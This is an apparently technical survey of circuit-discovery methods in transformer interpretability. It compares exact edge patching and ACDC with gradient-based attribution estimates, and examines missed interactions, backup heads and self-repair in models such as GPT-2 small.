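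Batching runs many patched copies of a prompt through the GPU together. The amount of arithmetic stays the same, but larger batches reduce the GPU's idle time until its memory or processors are full. Lower numerical precision reduces the computing resources each pass needs. *PAHQ* (2025) applies mixed precision to ACDC, in tests on GPT-2 and smaller models. AutoCircuit, a library introduced in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), ran ACDC much faster than the official code on a two-layer model with 0.5 million parameters.

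All of these reduce the compute needed by a factor that barely depends on the size of the model. Doubling the number of nodes quadruples the number of pairs, which cancels a fourfold speed-up.

### Why pruning doesn't remove the problem

ACDC reduces the number of tests because it can skip every edge into a node that has already lost all its outgoing edges. If this happens to half the heads in each layer, ACDC can skip about half the tests.

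But ACDC still has to test every possible sender to each surviving node, including the senders it goes on to reject. Head 9.9 in GPT-2 small has 118 possible senders and three inputs, so keeping it takes 354 tests even if only two of its edges survive. A head in the last layer of the 32-layer model has 1,024 possible senders. Even if a behaviour needed the same number of heads in both models, finding its circuit would take more passes in the larger one. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) also identifies the number of edges to evaluate as what limits ACDC's scaling.

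Each ACDC test depends on the results of earlier ones, so a researcher can batch the prompts but can't simply batch the edges. With plain edge patching, a GPU can process many edges at once. Each ACDC run also covers only one threshold, so comparing several thresholds requires a separate run for each.

### Measured run times

Conmy and colleagues report that one ACDC run on IOI took 8 minutes on an Nvidia A100 GPU. It used 50 prompts and did not separate queries, keys and values. Some larger runs, which kept more than a tenth of the edges, took several hours.

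Without that separation, GPT-2 small has 11,611 edges by the count above. If ACDC tested all of them in the 8-minute run, each test on the 50 prompts took about 41 milliseconds. At that rate, testing all 805,681 edges of the 32-layer model would take more than nine hours. The actual run would take longer, because each pass through the larger model is much slower.

Published comparisons have therefore dropped exact methods for larger models. For *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) ran exact edge patching on GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5 0.5B. They left the entries for Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B blank, explaining that the run time becomes intractable as models grow. Even on the small models they used fewer examples than for other methods, which they suspect may have hurt the results. Senthil Kumar compared circuit-finding methods on 32 combinations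 of task and model, but ran ACDC on only the eight where he considered the amount of computation manageable.

He ran into the same limit when testing pairs of edges inside circuits. His method retrains a model so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges, and the resulting circuits were small enough that he could ablate every pair in 48 runs, for a total of 169,476 ablations. Ordinary circuits found without retraining would have needed a median of 55 times as many ablations at matching accuracy. He projected that ablating every pair in the ordinary circuits would take less than a day in only 15 of the 32 combinations.

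"Intractable" here partly reflects researchers' software and budgets. A forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so an 8-billion-parameter model needs about $3.2 \times 10^{11}$ operations for a 20-token prompt. The 80.6 million passes in the first table would take $2.6 \times 10^{19}$ operations, which a GPU sustaining $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second would finish in about 18 hours. The 8-minute ACDC run was far slower for the size of its model, which suggests that overhead takes up much of the time. A well-funded laboratory could probably afford a complete graph of direct connections in an 8-billion-parameter model, at least for short prompts and one kind of corruption.

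The same laboratory couldn't go much further by brute force. The 805,681 edges form about 325 billion pairs, and testing every pair on a single prompt would take one GPU about eight years at the same ideal speed.

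## How well do gradient estimates replace patching each edge?

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, uses the gradient of the output score to estimate the effect of a patch without carrying it out. It can score all 805,681 edges of the 32-layer model with three passes per pair of prompts, instead of one pass per edge. The estimates usually rank the most important components near the top, but individual scores can be badly wrong. The most harmful errors give low scores to components that matter.

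### Predicting a patch from a slope

The gradient of the output score $O$ is a list of slopes. For each number in an activation, it gives how fast $O$ changes when that number changes slightly. If $O$ were a straight-line function of the activation, the slopes would predict the effect of any patch exactly. Attribution patching assumes that it is. For noising a component $u$ with activation $a_u$,

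$$O(a_u^{\mathrm{crp}}) - O(a_u^{\mathrm{cln}}) \approx (a_u^{\mathrm{crp}} - a_u^{\mathrm{cln}})^\top \left.\frac{\partial O}{\partial a_u}\right|_{a_u^{\mathrm{cln}}}.$$

The gradient estimate is a first-order Taylor expansion, so it uses the slope and ignores curvature. Suppose a head's output has two numbers, which change from (2, 1) on the clean prompt to (−1, 1.5) on the corrupted one, and the slopes of the lead of "Mary" over "John" with respect to them are 0.4 and −0.2. The predicted change is $-3 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times (-0.2) = -1.3$, so the patch should cut the lead by 1.3.

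The activations come from two forward passes, one per prompt. One backward pass is enough to get the slopes, because backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, computes the slope for every activation at once.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied this to edges and called the result edge attribution patching (EAP). Patching the edge from $u$ to $v$ changes the input of $v$, written $z_v$, by the difference between the two outputs of $u$. The estimated effect is therefore

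$$\hat{\Delta}_{uv} = (a_u^{\mathrm{crp}} - a_u^{\mathrm{cln}})^\top \left.\frac{\partial O}{\partial z_v}\right|_{\mathrm{cln}}.$$

The input of $v$ is a sum, so one set of slopes at that input works for every sender. In GPT-2 small, a researcher stores 157 differences, one per sender, and 445 sets of slopes, one per receiving input. Multiplying them in pairs, one pair per edge, gives all 32,491 edge scores. The number of edges still grows with the square of the number of components, but scoring each edge now takes only a product of two short vectors. For GPT-2 small, all the products together need less arithmetic than one forward pass.

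Syed and colleagues rank the edges by absolute score and keep the top ones. ACDC usually measures the change in output with KL divergence, but EAP can't, because the divergence from the intact model is at its minimum of zero on the clean run, so every gradient there is zero. Syed and colleagues instead use measures such as the logit difference. Because EAP ranks by absolute value, an edge that lowers the logit difference can still rank highly.

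The first-order estimate for patching two components together is the sum of their separate estimates, so the estimated interaction is always zero. Although edge attribution patching (EAP) can replace patching each edge individually, it therefore can't replace patching components in pairs to measure how they interact.

### When the slope is zero

Let $O(a) = \min(a, 1)$, so the output rises with $a$ until it reaches 1 and then stays there. Suppose $a$ is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Replacing 3 with 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, but attribution patching predicts no change because the slope at 3 is zero. Denoising replaces 0 with 3. The slope at 0 is 1, so attribution patching predicts a rise of 3, but the true rise is 1.

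Integrated gradients corrects both errors by averaging the slope along the path between the two values. The slope is 1 for the third of the path between 0 and 1, and zero for the rest. The average is 1/3, and the predicted drop is $3 \times 1/3 = 1$, which is correct. In practice, a researcher samples the slope at a limited number of points, here the midpoints of equal steps:

| Where the slope comes from | Average slope | Predicted drop |
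|---|---|---|
| Clean value only | 0 | 0 |
| 5 points | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 10 points | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 100 points | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Exact patch | | 1 |

Michael Hanna and colleagues introduced the version for edges, EAP-IG, in 2024. *Beyond Patching* and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) both give flat regions like this one as the reason for using it. The original code takes the slope at the end of each step. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) takes it at the midpoint, which requires no extra computation. On smooth functions, the error then shrinks in proportion to the square of the number of steps.

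The usual version of EAP-IG moves the input embeddings from one prompt to the other in steps, running the model forward and backward at each one. With ten steps, it takes roughly ten times as much computation as EAP, but it still scores all the edges at once. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that EAP-IG found better-performing circuits than EAP on all 11 combinations of task and model in Mueller and colleagues' MIB benchmark.

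Adding steps does not make this version of EAP-IG converge on the exact edge score, because it moves every activation at once and a patch moves only one. For example, suppose the output is $O = \min(a + b, 1)$, and both activations are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching $a$ alone changes nothing, because $b$ keeps the output at 1. When both activations rise together from 0 to 1, the slope for each is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so EAP-IG gives each a score of 0.5. This score misestimates the effect of a single patch, but it does reveal a redundant pair that single patches miss.

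Following the path of each patch separately removes this difference, but the compute needed again grows with the number of components. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate that it takes about 25 GPU-days per task with ten steps for the attention heads of models with at least 8 billion parameters.

### The 2023 comparison with ACDC

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks for which earlier researchers had worked out circuits by hand: IOI, completing a date with a later year, and the Python docstring task. They varied how many edges each method kept and plotted the share of hand-found edges it recovered against the share of other edges it wrongly included. The area under this curve is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random one.

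EAP had the largest area on two of the three tasks and the highest average, while ACDC with KL divergence did better on the third. EAP's speed advantage was far larger, though Syed and colleagues overstate it by writing that the number of passes in ACDC grows exponentially with the number of nodes. ACDC tests each edge at most once, so the number of passes grows with the square of the number of nodes.

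The gradient estimates were better at ranking edges than at predicting the size of their effects. The docstring model was small enough to patch every edge exactly, and the estimates fitted the exact effects poorly, with an $R^2$ of 0.27. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, so a typical estimate was about twice the true effect. For the worst outliers, the effect levelled off as the edge moved towards its corrupted value, so the gradient at the start overestimated it.

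A ranking of edges can still be useful despite errors of this kind if important edges score far from zero. On IOI, only six edges outside the hand-found circuit had scores beyond ±0.25. The comparison also scores methods by how well they match circuits that people found by hand, and those circuits are incomplete. The comparison was a good reason to adopt gradient estimates in 2023, but it covered only three tasks on very small models, and better estimates have since appeared.

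### Two ways to miss an important component

Underestimates are more serious than overestimates. A researcher can easily correct an overestimate by patching the component, but nobody checks a component with a score near zero. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, looked for these false negatives in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They studied nodes rather than edges, and found two main causes.

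Gradient estimates can be far too small when attention is saturated. The softmax inside a head turns raw scores into weights that sum to 1, and it is nearly flat when one position has almost all the weight. Suppose a head has two positions to attend to, and the first has a raw score higher by 8, which gives it a weight of 0.9997. A corrupted query reverses the gap, and the weight falls to 0.0003. The slope of the weight with respect to the gap is only 0.00034 at the clean value. Since the gap changes by 16, the predicted fall is $16 \times 0.00034 \approx 0.005$, which is more than 180 times too small.

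Kramár and colleagues therefore recalculate the attention weights exactly, combining the corrupted queries with the clean keys, or the reverse. They then multiply the change in the weights by the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less computation than two forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation, which can turn a small error in one part of an effect into a large error in the total. Suppose a component raises the output score by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large, the estimated total is $1.00 - 0.99 = 0.01$, a tenth of the true value.

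Their fix, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. When the blocked layer carries the −0.90, the estimate returns to 1.00. Averaging the absolute estimates over all the repetitions keeps the component visible. A 32-layer model needs 32 extra backward passes, or about half as many if the researcher reuses intermediate results.

Together, the two fixes are called AtP\*. In a test on factual recall in the 12-billion-parameter model, recalculating the attention weights removed most of the false negatives among attention components, and GradDrop recovered several missed neurons. GradDrop helped less when effects were averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt. Kramár and colleagues recommend plain attribution patching for neurons in that case. They expect both fixes to work for edges too.

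### Changing the backward pass

Two methods keep the single backward pass but change the slopes used in it. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) takes its rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for dividing a network's output among its inputs. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) presents the other method, GIM (gradient interaction modifications).

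| Operation | RelP | GIM |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Holds the scaling factor constant | Holds the scaling factor constant |
| Attention weights | Holds them constant | Takes the softmax slope at a higher temperature |
| Activation function | Treats it as multiplication by a constant | No change |
| Products of two activations | Halves the slope in gated MLP layers | Halves the slope in gated MLP layers, between queries and keys, and between attention weights and values |

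The halving corrects double counting. In an example from Edin and colleagues, an input $x = 3$ feeds both a query, $4x$, and a key, $5x$. Their product is $20x^2 = 180$, so setting $x$ to zero lowers it by 180. The slope at 3 is 120, so the ordinary estimate is $3 \times 120 = 360$, twice the true change. Halving the slope gives 180. But a component that feeds only the query is not double counted, so halving makes its score half what it should be. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the correction is too coarse for such cases.

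Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with exact patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the effects measured by exact patching was 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP's improvement was also large for the residual stream, where Nanda had found that normalisation makes the linear estimate unreliable. It was smaller for attention outputs.

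RelP also gives every edge into an attention head's queries or keys a score of zero, because it holds the attention weights constant and no gradient reaches them. The graph would therefore omit the edges from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries, which are among the best-tested connections in the IOI circuit. RelP suits MLP neurons better. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Llama-3.1 8B on subject–verb agreement, where about 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the behaviour. RelP outperformed integrated gradients in almost all of the paper's comparisons, using one backward pass instead of ten.

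GIM keeps the gradient to queries and keys and addresses a problem that Edin and colleagues call "attention self-repair". Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two positions that contain the same information. Lowering the raw score of one moves weight to the other, and the output stays the same. The gradient for each score is therefore close to zero, even though lowering both would change the output. Edin and colleagues found 65 to 1,200 such cases per input on average, depending on the model and dataset. GIM raises the softmax temperature in the backward pass, which spreads the weights over more positions, including some with different information, so the gradient no longer vanishes.

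On MIB, GIM raised the average circuit performance score from 1.56 for EAP-IG to 2.13. But a GIM score estimates the effect of changing several attention scores together, which edge patching does not measure. When Zhang and Wang compared GIM with exact patches of single components, it was significantly less accurate than ordinary attribution patching in 12 of 13 tests.

### Combining several estimates

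Some entrants to the 2025 MIB shared task combined existing scores instead of changing the backward pass. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) averaged each edge's scores from EAP, EAP-IG on input embeddings, and a version of EAP-IG that interpolates activations. They also used EAP-IG scores as the starting point for edge pruning, a slower method that learns through training which edges to keep. Their hybrid averages the edge-pruning scores with the other three.

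| Method | Average circuit performance, three task–model combinations |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG on inputs | 1.59 |
| Average of three gradient methods | 1.59 |
| Edge pruning, starting from EAP-IG | 1.75 |
| Hybrid | 1.83 |

Averaging the gradient methods alone did not improve results overall, because an improvement on IOI offset a loss on multiple-choice questions. This is unsurprising, since all three methods rely on similar slopes and are likely to share some errors. Results improved when the average included edge pruning, which took 1,000 training steps for each task and model. Arad and colleagues describe another team that discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of prompts.

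### How close the estimates come to exact effects

Zhang and Wang measured the error of individual estimates on 14 combinations of task and model, whereas benchmark scores evaluate whole circuits. They averaged the error over the five components with the largest exact effects and expressed it as a share of the range of exact effects. The table shows six combinations, with ten steps per head for integrated gradients and five for a correction that also uses curvature.

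| Model and task | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients | Curvature correction | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 3.3% | 3.0% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8% | 3.2% | 2.9% | 24.8% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, IOI | 19.8% | not run | 3.5% | 30.6% |
| GPT-2 small, later year | 44.1% | 33.0% | 23.3% | 41.4% |
| Gemma-2 2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 40.6% | 40.7% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, factual recall | 53.2% | not run | 48.7% | 71.4% |

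The error depended much more on the task than on the size of the model, which may be partly because the prompts were corrupted differently. The corrupted IOI prompts used swapped names, while those for the other two tasks replaced a word with a random token, which can move activations further and into more unusual states. On factual recall, even the corrected estimates were far from the exact effects. Integrated gradients along each head's own path must become exact with enough steps, so ten steps were evidently too few.

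Here too, the estimates were better at ranking effects than at predicting their size. Zhang and Wang report Kendall rank correlations between estimated and exact effects from 0.35 on Pythia-410M to 0.72 on Gemma-2 2B. The estimates would therefore put two randomly chosen heads in the right order about 68% of the time on Pythia-410M and 86% of the time on Gemma-2 2B.

The curvature correction adds the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$, where $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from how later layers respond to the patch. The curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function was almost uncorrelated with the curvature that mattered, so a correction has to account for the rest of the network.

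The correction is less attractive as a replacement for patching because it needs a forward pass and two backward passes for each component, while an exact patch needs only one forward pass and leaves no error. The ratio of the curvature term to the first-order estimate has also been proposed as a warning sign, but calculating it takes the same second derivatives, so it is simpler to patch a head whose estimate looks unreliable.

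### Shortlisting with gradients, then patching

The most practical use of gradient estimates is therefore to rank all the edges by estimated effect and patch only those at the top. Testing the top 1% of edges in the 32-layer model takes about 8,057 passes per prompt instead of 805,681. At the ideal speed assumed earlier, 100 prompts would take 11 minutes instead of 18 hours. Syed and colleagues tried a version of this on the docstring task. They ran ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept and recovered the known circuit better than with EAP alone.

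Exact patching removes false positives from the shortlist, but it can't restore an edge that the gradients left out. If $R$ is the set of edges with real effects and $S$ the shortlist, then

$$\text{recall} \leq \frac{|R \cap S|}{|R|},$$

however accurate the second stage is. If 100 edges matter and 90 of them reach the shortlist, no amount of patching within it will find the other ten. Calculating this limit takes the exact scores that the shortlist avoids.

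In GPT-2 small, Zhang and Wang found that attribution patching underestimated the effect of head 4.11, a previous-token head in the IOI circuit, by a factor of 4.4. The head had the seventh-largest exact effect of all 144 heads, but attribution patching ranked it 27th, so a first-stage shortlist of 20 heads would have left it out. The shortlist would have included the other 19 of the 20 heads with the largest exact effects.

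Kramár and colleagues check the first stage without patching every component individually. They patch random subsets of components and compare the average effect of subsets that include a given component with that of subsets that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect outside the shortlist. The limit assumes that effects roughly add up, so a component that matters only in combination with others could still be missed.

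Exact measurements can also improve the estimates for unpatched components. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that many of the estimation errors on a single prompt have the same sign. They allowed 256 exact patches in each layer they tested. They used some to measure a sample of neurons from across the ranking, shifted every unmeasured estimate by the median error in that sample, and used the remaining patches to test the neurons with the largest estimates.

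In Gemma-2 9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, this correction reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time only on the largest estimates. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so the correction improved the estimated sizes much more than it improved the choice of which effects were largest. The sample has to cover the whole ranking, because the error went up in eight of nine settings when Zhang and colleagues calculated the shift from the top neurons alone.

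Learning each attention head's typical error from earlier prompts cut the error in estimated average effects on factual recall by 75% to 79% in two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On indirect object identification (IOI), however, it raised the error in one of the models by 52%.

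## Which interactions are missed when components are tested one at a time?

A shortlist can leave out important components even when every score comes from an exact patch, because a single patch measures what one component does while all the others stay in one state. Two components that can replace each other both score zero under noising, and two that work only as a pair both score zero under denoising. Keeping only the top-scoring components then discards the pairs with the largest interactions.

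*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes these interactions as OR and AND gates. Most circuit-finding methods use noising, so they tend to miss parts of OR gates. Testing the finished circuit doesn't reveal the missing parts, because a circuit with one input from each OR gate already reproduces the behaviour.

### A component and its bypass

Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed that a patch effect can include an interaction even when a researcher patches only one component. Information also reaches later layers through the component's bypass, which consists of the residual stream and the other heads in its layer. Later layers respond to the component and the bypass together, and if the response is nonlinear, part of it can't be attributed to either one alone.

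Measuring that part takes four runs. Let $Y$ be the output score, with the state of the bypass written first and the state of component $u$ second:

$$\mathrm{INT}_u = Y(\mathrm{cln}, \mathrm{cln}) - Y(\mathrm{crp}, \mathrm{cln}) - Y(\mathrm{cln}, \mathrm{crp}) + Y(\mathrm{crp}, \mathrm{crp}).$$

The first and last terms are the ordinary clean and corrupted runs, so each component adds only two patched runs. If either $u$ or its bypass is enough for the right answer, the four scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the interaction is −1. If the answer needs both, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the interaction is 1. Rearranging the formula gives

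$$\underbrace{Y(\mathrm{cln}, \mathrm{cln}) - Y(\mathrm{cln}, \mathrm{crp})}_{\text{noising effect}} = \underbrace{Y(\mathrm{crp}, \mathrm{cln}) - Y(\mathrm{crp}, \mathrm{crp})}_{\text{denoising effect}} + \mathrm{INT}_u.$$

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the noising effect the natural indirect effect and the denoising effect the pure indirect effect. This can cause confusion because Pearl used "natural indirect effect" for the denoising quantity. Under either naming, the interaction is the difference between the noising and denoising effects, and anyone who has patched in both directions can calculate it.

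Calling the denoising effect "pure" is slightly misleading. It excludes the interaction, but it still measures the component in one context, with everything else corrupted. Subtracting the interaction from a noising score only changes the context in which the component is measured.

### When the interaction vanishes

The size of the interaction depends on how far the component and its bypass move between the two prompts, and on how curved the later layers are:

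$$\mathrm{INT}_u = \delta_u^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B.$$

Here $\delta_u$ and $\delta_B$ are the changes in the component's output and in the bypass, and $\bar{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output score, averaged over the region between the four runs. The interaction is zero if either change is zero, or if the later layers respond to the two changes additively. Layers that are affine (a linear map plus a constant) over that region respond additively, and so do the later layers in most of the compiled models that researchers use as test cases.

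The formula multiplies two changes, so halving the distance between the prompts cuts the interaction to roughly a quarter, while the patch effects fall only by about half. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the consequence by ranking attention heads by their noising effects and again by their denoising effects. A Spearman correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical.

| Task and corruption | Model | Rank correlation |
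|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, singular and plural swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Later year | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Later year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

Some of this disagreement may be harmless, because many heads have effects near zero in both directions and their order hardly matters. The correlation doesn't show whether the heads that change rank are important.

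Using very similar prompts would avoid most of the interaction, but it also hides some components. When the corrupted IOI prompt only swaps the names, noising leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26. One of them, head 5.5, ranks second when the corrupted prompt has three unrelated names. The original and swapped prompts both repeat a name, so the output of heads that respond to repetition presumably changes very little.

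### What each ranking leaves out

The IOI circuit is a good place to look for false negatives because Wang and colleagues ablated groups of heads as well as single ones. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the effect of each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompt pairs, using three unrelated names for the corruption. Effects are in units of logit difference and are ranked from most positive to most negative.

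| Head | Group | Denoising effect (rank) | Noising effect (rank) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 (1) | +0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 (4) | +0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | +1.214 (1) | +1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 (19) | +1.082 (2) | +1.062 |
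| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 (63) | +0.544 (5) | +0.544 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | +0.365 |

Head 9.9 has the largest denoising effect of any head, but corrupting it in a clean run (noising) reduces the model's performance very little. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers fall from ranks 4–12 under denoising to ranks 15–128 under noising.

Denoising misses a different part of the circuit. It ranks only one of the nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads in the top 26, while noising ranks all nine there. These heads help the name movers avoid the repeated name. The corrupted prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so changing where the name movers attend in that prompt can't do much to make the model predict either name.

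By these ranks, a shortlist of 26 heads would include 19 of the 26 circuit heads under noising and 14 under denoising. Together, the two shortlists would include 23 of them. The remaining three, heads 10.7, 11.10 and 11.2, have large negative effects, so ranking by absolute size would recover them. It would also move name mover 9.6 from 142nd to ninth in the noising ranking. Patching in both directions and ignoring the sign of the effect therefore avoids many false negatives with little computation. However, this circuit is a fairly easy test because Wang and colleagues used similar interventions to find it.

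A component can still score zero in both directions if its effects on the output cancel. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates this with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. The boulder made him duck, and ducking saved him, but he would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a component can affect a second component that affects the answer, yet have no net effect on the answer.

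Mueller found a related gap in a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M. A layer 3 feature that promotes the next number had no incoming edges. He repeated the search using that feature's activation as the target instead of the model's answer. In the new graph, the feature was connected to earlier ones that detect individual numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences. Scoring components by their effect on later activations reveals such features, but it also adds many components that matter little to the behaviour.

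### How group effects break down

Corrupting several components together adds interactions among them. Writing $N$ for a noising effect and $I$ for an interaction, the effect of corrupting three components is

$$N_{ABC} = N_A + N_B + N_C + I_{AB} + I_{AC} + I_{BC} + I_{ABC}.$$

Each pairwise term is the joint effect of two components minus their separate effects. The last term is the remaining effect that the single effects and pairwise terms don't explain. A group of $n$ components has $2^n - 1$ terms.

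Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction between each of the four S-inhibition heads and each of the nine heads that supply them with information about the repeated name. All 36 interactions were negative, from −0.004 to −0.503. The strongest was between heads 5.5 and 8.6. Corrupting them separately reduces performance by 1.082 and 1.214, a total of 2.296, but corrupting both together reduces it by only about 1.79. Once 8.6 is corrupted, much of what 5.5 contributes can no longer reach the output.

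Under noising, a negative interaction is consistent with two components in a chain, and a positive one with two components that can replace each other. This rule assumes that both components support the right answer. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover had positive interactions, although these heads don't replace each other. The harm done by the negative name movers depends on the S-inhibition heads, and corrupting S-inhibition head 8.6 halves the harm done by negative name mover 10.7.

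Measuring pairs of components can also correct an existing circuit diagram. In the circuit for completing a date with a later year, earlier researchers had described the first few MLP layers mostly as a chain. Ablating MLP 1 alone lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 alone lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the two. This suggests that their functions overlap, which neither single ablation reveals.

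Interactions between large groups can be even larger. Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads add 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit is intact, but push the model towards the wrong name when the circuit is ablated. Faithfulness tests ablate everything outside a circuit, so they measure the effect of these heads only when the circuit is intact.

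### Backup heads and self-repair

Self-repair is when later components make up for an ablated one. Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads in GPT-2 small came from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. On 1,209 factual prompts, they ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer could contribute more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit (score) of the leading answer, also lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit.

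*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the measurement to single heads and ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 directly to the logit of the correct token, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair accounts for the other 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied widely between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's direct contribution.

By one estimate, normalisation might produce 30% of the apparent backup effect seen when a head is removed. Before computing logits, a model divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head's output often shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller factor and every remaining contribution becomes larger, which can look like backup even when no other component has compensated.

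Ahmad and colleagues tested whether compensating components switch on only after a failure. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they identified one or two neurons that carry more than half of a true-or-false verdict. They then moved these neurons in steps from their normal value ($\lambda = 1$) to their value for the opposite verdict ($\lambda = -1$). The contribution of a later unit $r$ roughly followed a straight line:

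$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Of 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A unit with a negative slope pushes against the main signal, but less so as the signal weakens. A unit that switched on only after a failure would produce a bend instead of a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the sample was not random. If the result holds more widely, many backups already have an effect in the intact model, often a negative one, which is another reason to keep negative scores.

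### Testing again after removing a group

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) looks for backups by ablating each head in the intact model, then removing a chosen group and ablating each remaining head again. Heads whose effects grow the most are the likely backups. The paper also proves that a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model as an irrelevant component. When it does, no score based on these measurements can tell the two apart.

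On IOI, zeroing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. Ablating them together with the eight backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as expected from the separate effects. The table shows the chance that each method ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head.

| Method | Chance of ranking the backup higher |
|---|---|
| Single ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
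| Best gradient method in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Change in a gradient estimate after removing the name movers | 0.938 |
| Change in the ablation effect after removing the name movers | 0.941 |

The exact version takes 283 forward passes per prompt, and the gradient version does almost as well with far fewer passes. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other groups of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40, so the result depends on removing the right group.

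The score of 0.941 partly reflects how Wang and colleagues chose the backups. They knocked out the name movers and then picked heads with a large direct effect, and Gong and colleagues also measure what changes after that removal. Evidence from other cases is weaker. In tests on 12 groups of heads with several functions, the ranking agreed with measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. On eight other models, the selected induction heads always beat random heads but beat each model's next-strongest induction heads on only five.

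### Joint ablations in other models

Several 2026 papers compare joint and single ablations in models other than GPT-2 small, with mixed results. The largest discrepancy is in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026), which studied small transformers trained to reverse or sort sequences. Ablating a set of early components together did 14 times as much damage as expected from their individual effects. Ye criticises gradient methods for ranking these components highly, since ablating them one at a time hardly matters. But the joint result suggests that the gradient scores reflected a real contribution.

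*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports a similar contrast in GPT-2 large. Ablating its five strongest induction heads removed only 3.6% of the model's advantage on repeated text, while ablating a group of 184 heads, a quarter of the model's total, removed all of it. Ablating the larger group also badly damaged predictions on ordinary text. Ablating random groups of the same size removed more than 20% of the advantage, so some of the effect was general damage.

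*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies models that must choose between what an image shows and what they learned in training. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-VL, ablating 21 heads together changed many answers, and in 85.5% of those cases no single ablation was enough. The figure was 35.3% in the smaller PaliGemma. These percentages don't prove that the heads interact, because 21 separate effects could add up to change an answer even if each is too small to change it alone.

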